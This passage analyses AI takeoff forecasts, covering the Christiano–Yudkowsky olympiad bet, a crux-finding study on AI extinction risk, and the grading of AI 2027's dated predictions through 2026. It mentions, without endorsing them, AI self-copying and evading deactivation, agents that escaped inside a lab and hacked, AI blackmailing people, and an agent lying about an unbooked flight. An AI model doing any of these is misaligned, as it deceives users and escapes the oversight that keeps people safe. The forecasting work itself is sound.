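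Progress can be hard to predict even when it is gradual. OpenAI's Alexander Wei described the path to gold as a series of tests that take top humans about 0.1 minutes, then 1, then 10, then 100. AI progressed through them without skipping a step. The forecasters were roughly right that progress would be gradual, but they badly misjudged its speed.

Someone who started with Christiano's estimates should therefore update less than he announced. If a gold without the hardest problem counts as half the evidence of a full success, the probability of a hard takeoff should rise from 30% to about 40%, not 50%. Even that seems too high, given how gradual the progress was. The change in his timelines holds up better, and by the time of the medal many people in the field already put the probability for 2040 well above 40%.

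### From contest problems to research

Treating the bet as evidence about takeoff assumes that olympiad skill is related to the abilities that would drive one. Several people doubted this in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a 2023 discussion. They argued that because computers can check formal proofs, an AI can practise mathematics against itself, as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, and might likewise be useless at everything else.

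Christiano disagreed. He thought olympiad problems were easier than real research but not very far from it. The main difference, in his view, was that the hardest research problems take people a hundred to a thousand times as long. He would have been surprised if a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power and suitable training data couldn't take an AI from winning gold to doing research that transforms the world.

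The objection was fair to AlphaProof but fits the 2025 winners much less well, because they were language models writing ordinary prose, and OpenAI planned to use the same techniques in its later general models.

Many mathematicians still expected the next step to take a long time. Willison (2025) quotes Daniel Litt, who wrote that week that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, though he allowed that the obstacles might fall soon. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude. When Christiano published the bet, OpenAI had just announced a theorem prover that could solve two olympiad problems. The gold medal followed in under three and a half years, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under five.

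That is very fast, and people could watch each stage, from the silver to the gold to the research results. It fits Christiano's guess that AI would take years, rather than decades, to cross the human range in a given skill. Yudkowsky can answer that the stages are getting shorter and that the progress barely affected the world economy. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because Christiano had said from the start that theorem proving has little economic impact, and Mechanize estimated in 2025 that automating mathematics would be worth less than 1% as much as automating software engineering.

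Mathematics also gives an AI that thinks quickly an unusual advantage, because it needs no laboratory or factory and a computer can check a formal proof. But most AI research requires training a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and chips. So the nearly five years from two olympiad problems to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are probably closer to a lower limit on how long AI needs to cross the human range in AI research than to a typical case.

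## Joint attempts by opponents to agree on decisive observations

Christiano and Yudkowsky talked for days before they found one dated event to disagree about, and the resulting bet was only weak evidence about takeoff. Others have searched more methodically. In 2021, a group of researchers split takeoff into separate questions to see where people disagree. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for observations that would change their minds. In 2025, the *AI 2027* team and two of its best-known critics wrote an essay together about what they all expect to see.

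### Four questions inside takeoff

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* belongs to a project that mapped the arguments about AI risk in modelling software. It replaces "will takeoff be fast?" with four questions about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all the economically useful information-processing that people do. The researchers also wrote down how they thought three well-known people and a generic sceptic would answer:

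| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improving AI cause an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will ability jump around that time for some other reason? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow once the technology matures? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
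| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be an intelligence explosion, and with Hanson about nearly everything else. Hanson differs from the sceptic only in expecting very fast economic growth. He can expect this without an intelligence explosion because farming and industry each greatly shortened the economy's doubling time. Extrapolating from those two changes alone gives a next doubling time of days to weeks.

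In this model, an explosion driven by software needs three conditions: further improvements in intelligence don't become steeply harder, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and progress is limited mainly by thinking rather than by a physical process that can't be sped up. Hardware could also drive an explosion. If AIs design better and cheaper chips, people can run more AIs, which design still better chips, so the AI population could explode even if no single AI got smarter. The researchers add that software and hardware might sustain an explosion together when neither could alone.

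A jump without self-improvement could happen when a system gains the one essential part it lacked. The researchers' example is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, which probably does very little when it is 99% finished. A jump could also happen if few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one covers a large part of the distance. The researchers suggest that AI has had three major paradigms so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. They would count at most two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs as "few". Opponents could check the number of breakthroughs against these limits, although the researchers admit they haven't settled what a breakthrough is.

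Splitting the questions also helps show which one a piece of evidence bears on. If ability jumps, the first project to make the jump will probably be alone in front, but an explosion could speed up every project evenly. So OpenAI and Anthropic staying close to each other is mild evidence against a jump and very little evidence for or against an explosion.

The researchers also raise Yudkowsky's complaint that smooth test scores can hide jumps in usefulness. In their example, ten times as much computing power takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test, which is on trend, but the larger model can plan a year ahead instead of a day. They add that evidence about usefulness may not arrive until AI is close to human level.

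### Searching for cruxes about extinction

In 2022, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues had specialists argue for four months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The specialists were more worried about threats to humanity, especially from AI. Neither side changed the other's views much, even though the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

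In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied why people disagree about whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The study was not about takeoff. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the worried group. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the median worried participant put it at 25%.

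The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that would resolve by 2030 and gave people about ten minutes to forecast each one. They also set four questions and gave people about an hour for each.

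For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then scored each question by how much the answer should change a person's forecast on average. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If AI gains that ability, your forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, your forecast would fall to 15.7%. Even a question that shifts your forecast this much is worth only about 2% as much, by the project's scoring, as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Most of the real questions scored lower.

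A second score measured how much closer two people's forecasts would be once they knew the answer to a question. In the organisers' example of a nearly perfect crux, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their disagreement will be resolved by 2030.

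No real question came close to this. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median worried participant gave such a conclusion a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

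The organisers illustrate the effect with two participants, pseudonymously called Blake and Yael, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's forecast rises to 30.5% while Blake, the sceptic, barely moves from 0.2%, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If METR doesn't find them, Yael's forecast falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. Their combined forecast of that finding is 22%, so the probability-weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues score disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get a reduction of about 5%, or 1.2 points. By either measure, the best crux that 22 people found in two months would leave about 95% of this disagreement in place.

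By the end, the medians had moved to 0.12% and 20%, but little of that movement came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments.

Each group would learn most from seeing its own kind of expert change their mind. For the worried group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this wouldn't change their forecasts. On average, learning the answer would leave a typical pair of opponents about 10% further apart.

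These results come from a few people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, and the ranking of many questions could be due to chance. The organisers also didn't ask what people would conclude if several surprising things happened together. Several surprises might change people's views much more than any one of them, which is why Christiano had suggested judging surprises in batches.

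### The disagreement about takeoff underneath

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

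The typical sceptic expects centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, a far slower takeoff than anything Christiano has in mind. The sceptics thought that the last 5% of tasks would include important jobs, as happened with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag well behind mental ones. They also thought AI might run short of useful training data, or that people might build powerful AI and decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave this last possibility about a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the worried group.

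The worried participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research soon after it arrives. They also doubted that a dangerous AI would need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

One worried participant made a good case that takeoff matters to the sceptics' forecasts. Most extinction scenarios assume an AI much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is smooth, many AIs may be nearly as capable as the best one, and some will have their own reasons to stop it from hacking into military computers, for example.

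The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to an AI disaster in the next thousand years, counting extinction, the loss of half the population, or a very large fall in well-being. The worried group put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it later.

### How the questions stand in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but a few already look different. The table gives each group's median forecasts, with the worried group's first.

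| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | Open |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own costly AI after the AI seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.2% | May have happened |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Probably happened |
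| The computing power needed for top results on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.3% | Open |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys AI software that is better at writing AI software | 10%, 2% | 30%, 0.21% | Open |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12%, 5% | 10%, 0.05% | Moving the other way |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as novel as a mathematical result can be, although Alpöge found it together with Claude, which could matter if the criterion is read strictly. The sceptics had thought such an achievement twice as likely as the worried group did. Neither group expected it to change its estimate much. The median worried participant would become slightly less worried, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%.

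The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 bear on two of the questions. Autonomous hacking is on the project's list of power-seeking behaviour, so the question about disabling an AI has resolved yes if OpenAI disabled the underlying model in response. Stopping a few running agents probably wouldn't count. People caught these agents, so the episode doesn't show that AI can "evade deactivation". That phrase could mean restarting a copy whenever someone deletes one, or the much harder task of breaking into secure data centres and running there.

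The 100-fold fall in computing power is the closest thing on the list to a test of fast takeoff, because it would be hard to explain unless AI were finding ways to improve itself. It would favour the worried group's forecasts over the sceptics' by 7.5 to 1, while its absence would favour the sceptics' forecasts by less than 1.2 to 1.

One question from the 2022 tournament has clearly resolved. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. The specialists were closer, but both groups predicted too late a date, and comparing their forecasts with each other could not have revealed that shared error.

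### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. They think the main limit on a technology is how long people and organisations take to adopt it, and that better AI can't remove this limit by itself.

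That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a workshop at CSET, a research centre on technology and security policy. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The two teams then wrote an essay about their common ground with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

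Their agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans do, faster and cheaper. Both teams think AI will be a roughly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that if AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. They also expect industries to hand tasks over to AI slowly, as trust in the systems grows.

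Both teams thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark the leading companies were then reporting. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might pick a flight you don't like, but an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing, and then lie about it.

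They expected the world to look basically the same in early 2029, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely", since their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

That forecast already looks shaky, even though both sides agreed on it. The Riemann proof came more than two years before the date the two teams had in mind. Alpöge's part in the proof means it wasn't fully independent discovery, and you could argue about whether mathematics is science.

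### What each team said would move it

Narayanan and Kapoor said that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They also admitted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement, which here means AI that fully automates AI research. AI that writes most of a company's code isn't enough.

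There may also be an earlier test. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell such assistants, so the result depends on how often they can fail and still count as working. The flight to Paris is a sensible standard. An assistant that passed it every time would count against Narayanan's view, but one that sometimes failed would not count against *AI 2027*, which also predicts such failures.

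Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen didn't name a comparable event in the essay. They had moved their median dates back two to four years since April, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their model. They have since graded their own scenario and found that progress was slower than it predicted. They also named RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It would be more useful to know what scores, by what date, would make them doubt that automation was coming.

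A reader of the essay asked both teams what evidence over the next two or three years would most change their minds. The reader also described an awkward middle case, in which AI does 60–70% of the work of AI research but people still supply the new ideas. The account the two teams share implies that the human work would then limit overall progress, so both could say they had expected this outcome.

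The teams ended by promising to keep working on metrics that would show in advance which of their two predicted futures was coming. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. They also said they planned to finish a book in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

### Different forecasts or different readings?

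The two teams behind the essay mostly disagree about what the same observations mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI could fix software bugs in a test better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between tests and real work, but thinks it is smaller. A perfect benchmark score would therefore change neither team's view much, but a direct measurement of how much real work AI takes over could favor one view over the other.

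The Forecasting Research Institute's participants also disagreed about how likely the observations were. One question was whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070, which is close to the kind of growth Christiano expects in a slow takeoff. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every worried participant did. You might expect a difference this large to make the question an excellent crux.

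But the participants couldn't agree on what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Both groups were divided. Some participants thought fast growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, since they were getting so much useful work out of it. Others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both interpretations are reasonable, so even if growth proved Christiano right about takeoff, it might not settle whether catastrophe had become more or less likely.

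People can read the same precisely worded question about a future event and picture different things. If you ask whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine one that holds off powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory test that meets the definition on a technicality. This is part of why their answers differ.

Strong AGI is the one observation in the joint essay that both teams would interpret in much the same way. Neither team thinks it likely before 2029, so an onlooker would learn much more from its arrival by then than from its absence, as with Christiano's bet on growth. But a warning would be most useful before strong AGI arrives, when the two teams expect to see nearly the same things.

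## AI 2027, a fast-takeoff forecast with dated predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and numbers for what its team expected to see before strong AGI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until the company has superintelligence at the end of 2027. The story includes benchmark scores, revenues, amounts of computing power and research speeds so that people could later check its accuracy.

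AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when companies sell AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito. The assistants bungle tasks, and few people use them. Coding agents do better. They sometimes save programmers days of work, and they score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres, which will let it train a model with 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. By the end of 2026 the leading company takes in $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

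OpenBrain uses its best AI mainly to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. The multiplier excludes gains from extra computing power.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
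| January 2027 | Almost matches the best experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Codes better than any human, and much faster | 4 |
| August 2027 | Dominates AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

AI 2027 predicts that if nobody slows down, superintelligence will arrive in December 2027. In this forecast, the whole takeoff, from AI that automates coding to AI that is far better than people at every kind of thinking, happens within that year.

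In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that reality should turn out slower about four times in five. So it wouldn't be a failure for the team if events fell somewhat behind *AI 2027*, but it would be if they fell far behind.

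AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which also pushes its dates earlier. This method tends to give each step its most typical length. But a step that usually takes two months can easily take a year, while it can finish at most two months early. A story made of ten typical steps will therefore usually finish before the real sequence does.

### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each numerical prediction a "pace", where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion about two months later, while OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

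| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's in February 2025 |
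| Research speed-up from AI | Growing steadily | Far behind |

The grade for coding depends on whether progress is compared with the team's original forecasting model or with the graph it shared, which contained an error. METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace in the graph. Most readers saw only the graph, so 0.66 seems the fairer grade for what the team published.

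Averaging by category gave an overall pace of between 58% and 66%, which the team rounds to about 65%. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%. The team sensibly preferred the lower figure, even though it gave their forecast a worse grade. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the team thought the abilities people get out of that power were more uncertain and more important.

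The AI 2027 team thought most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, but admitted that some had been easy. Their forecast of the race between companies was a more serious miss. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team now estimates that the best American company leads by no more than two months. One reader complained that they hadn't said which company that was. So far the race looks more like the one Hanson expected.

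An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that essentially all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described progress as only weeks behind the scenario. But the scenario was less than five months old in August, so a month's delay means progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the delay would keep growing.

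By the summer of 2026, the estimated pace had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90% and used 75% as their working figure. The rise can't be read simply as progress catching up with the forecast, because they had also changed what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. They also split the research speed-up into separate public and internal estimates.

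They thought the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter, in which China's government merges its AI companies' research and concentrates computing power in one project, seemed to be a miss. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected they had picked a bad survey to measure it.

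### The research speed-up

The prediction that matters most for takeoff, how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, had one of the worst grades. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Second Thoughts objected that, by the team's own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. One of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the forecast, and that people don't usually pay for abilities that exist only on benchmarks. That is a good answer about usefulness in general, but it doesn't address the shortfall in research speed.

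Part of the shortfall comes from a revised starting point. After the team wrote the scenario, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI. The team later concluded that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their new estimate of that help at the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the year.

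Suppose you think AI speeds up research by 10% today and predict 20% in a year. You later learn that the speed-up was 3% at the start and is 10% now. It has more than tripled, but measured from your original estimate of 10%, it hasn't grown. AI Futures Project told a reader that this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. A forecast includes its starting point, so the team deserves a bad mark for misjudging the level. But the grade is a poor guide to how quickly the speed-up was growing, which matters more for what happens next.

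Even in 2026, nobody could measure the speed-up from AI well. Lifland and colleagues cite a later METR study in which AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought those figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, they estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast on average, though they may well have overestimated. Kokotajlo settled on a twofold speed-up. Research speeds up much less than coding, because experiments still take time.

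### What a 65% pace does to the dates

The team uses the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. From April 2025, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end was 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would begin around December 2027 and end in the middle of 2029.

The team then adjusted these dates further because they expected AI companies to find it harder to keep expanding their training runs and research staff as quickly as before. With that slowdown in their model, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. With the later figure of 75% and without the slowdown, they got full coding automation in mid-2027.

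This method stretches the takeoff along with everything before it. A one-year takeoff becomes about a year and a half, or two years with the adjustment. Nothing in 2025 supports that part of the calculation, since a late benchmark score is very weak evidence of how fast AI will improve once it does the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't simply adopt the result. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with about one more year to superintelligence. Lifland's median was the early 2030s, with about two more years to superintelligence.

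### The takeoff forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how they arrived at the scenario's one-year takeoff. They split the takeoff into three gaps and estimated how long human researchers would need to cross each one without AI's help or more computing power. They then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up the work.

The first gap runs from a *superhuman coder*, which does the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human programmer, to a *superhuman AI researcher*, which does the same for all of AI research. AI 2027 estimated that humans would probably need about four years to close this gap, with a 15% chance that the coder would already be good enough. In the forecast, a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress five times faster and a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times faster, so the four years of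 work would take between two and ten months. The simulation gave a median of a little under four months.

Humans would need about 19 years to close the second gap, which ends with an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, and about 95 years to close the last, which ends with superintelligence. But the multiplier rises to 250 and then to 2,000, so each gap takes four or five months. In total, more than a century of human research is done in about 13 months. The forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the scenario is slightly faster than the forecast's median.

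This forecast rests entirely on intuitive guesses, as the forecasters acknowledged in a disclaimer they added later in 2025. They justify the multipliers partly with surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. If the human research takes much longer than they guessed, or experiments slow AI down more, the 13 months could become many years.

No company has a superhuman coder yet, so this forecast has not come due. The grades for 2025 and 2026 are evidence about when takeoff might start, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be fast or slow, because Christiano would also have expected better agents, rising revenue and huge investment in the years before it.

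The first gap will be a strong test of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would take less than about a year, while a group of four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, allowed a little over two years. If AI takes over all the programming at a leading company and people are still doing the best research there a year later, that should count heavily against the team's view. The last gap is a much weaker test because their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and almost any outcome will fall inside it.

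### Orderly updates or moving targets

The team's forecasts got later over 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, replaced the models behind the scenario. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than theirs, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. After METR revised its time horizon measurements and new models kept to the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought full coding automation would require, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

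The last of these is a judgement about what the evidence means, so a critic could reasonably worry that he was changing the test after the fact. But people outside the team were changing their minds for similar reasons. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) cites as its main reasons that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations again.

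In August the team stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows how long a horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the second method subtracts one from the speed-up to get the part AI adds, and assumes this part doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and full automation at a speed-up of 20. The added part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

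The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date would be around November 2027. If the speed-up today were only 1.2, the top of METR's range, it would be the spring of 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team admits it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what it already believed, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting some of his.

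Kokotajlo's final median that August was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would happen after October 2070.

The team has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, as you'd hope from people who respond to evidence; someone protecting a failed prophecy would keep moving the date later. It also publishes its models and grades itself in public. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

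The team's forecasts are still hard to check. The "automated coder" they now forecast is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers, a somewhat easier standard than the scenario's superhuman coder. Since August their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not count against them. These changes are reasonable, but anyone checking whether the team was right has to remember which milestone and which condition applied at the time. A new forecasting model can also move the predicted date by three to five years, so the modelling choices matter about as much as the evidence.

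### Ahead of the scenario in November 2026

In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Only three months earlier, the *AI 2027* team had judged that reality was behind the scenario.

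The two statements are compatible because Mowshowitz compared one item and the team averaged many. In the scenario, algorithms improve four times as fast in March 2027. The team equates this with a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, because algorithms account for only about half of that progress. A doubling in autumn 2026 is therefore months early. Strictly, the comparison should use only the acceleration that AI caused. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 1.7 times and finds that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

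METR's range was wide, though, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. At 1.3, AI's own contribution would be about what the scenario has in early 2026, and this item would still be behind schedule. It also covers only one company. Choosing another item can lead to the opposite conclusion, which Naam (2026) reached the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario's task lengths with those OpenAI and Google measure on their own internal work, and found the scenario's more than a hundred times too long.

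METR's estimate was still a large surprise to the team. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three. A year earlier they had lengthened their timelines largely because they expected AI to help less with research before full automation. If METR is right, the original scenario was more accurate on this point than the more careful model that replaced it.

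All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The AI 2027 team reached the new dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. The team also kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and the median run had a superhuman researcher by February 2027. That February date deserves caution, because the runs they kept are rare ones from a model that had just missed badly, and the team couldn't say with confidence why it had missed. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, the dates were later.

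Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team has moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also argues that people should have made most of this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. That is a fair criticism of the team's timing, though it is sensible to trust an outside evaluator more than companies describing their own progress.

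### How other forecasters did

Progress has run at 70–90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, which compares well with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months.

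His own forecasts greatly underestimated progress, though he was more bullish than most forecasters. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

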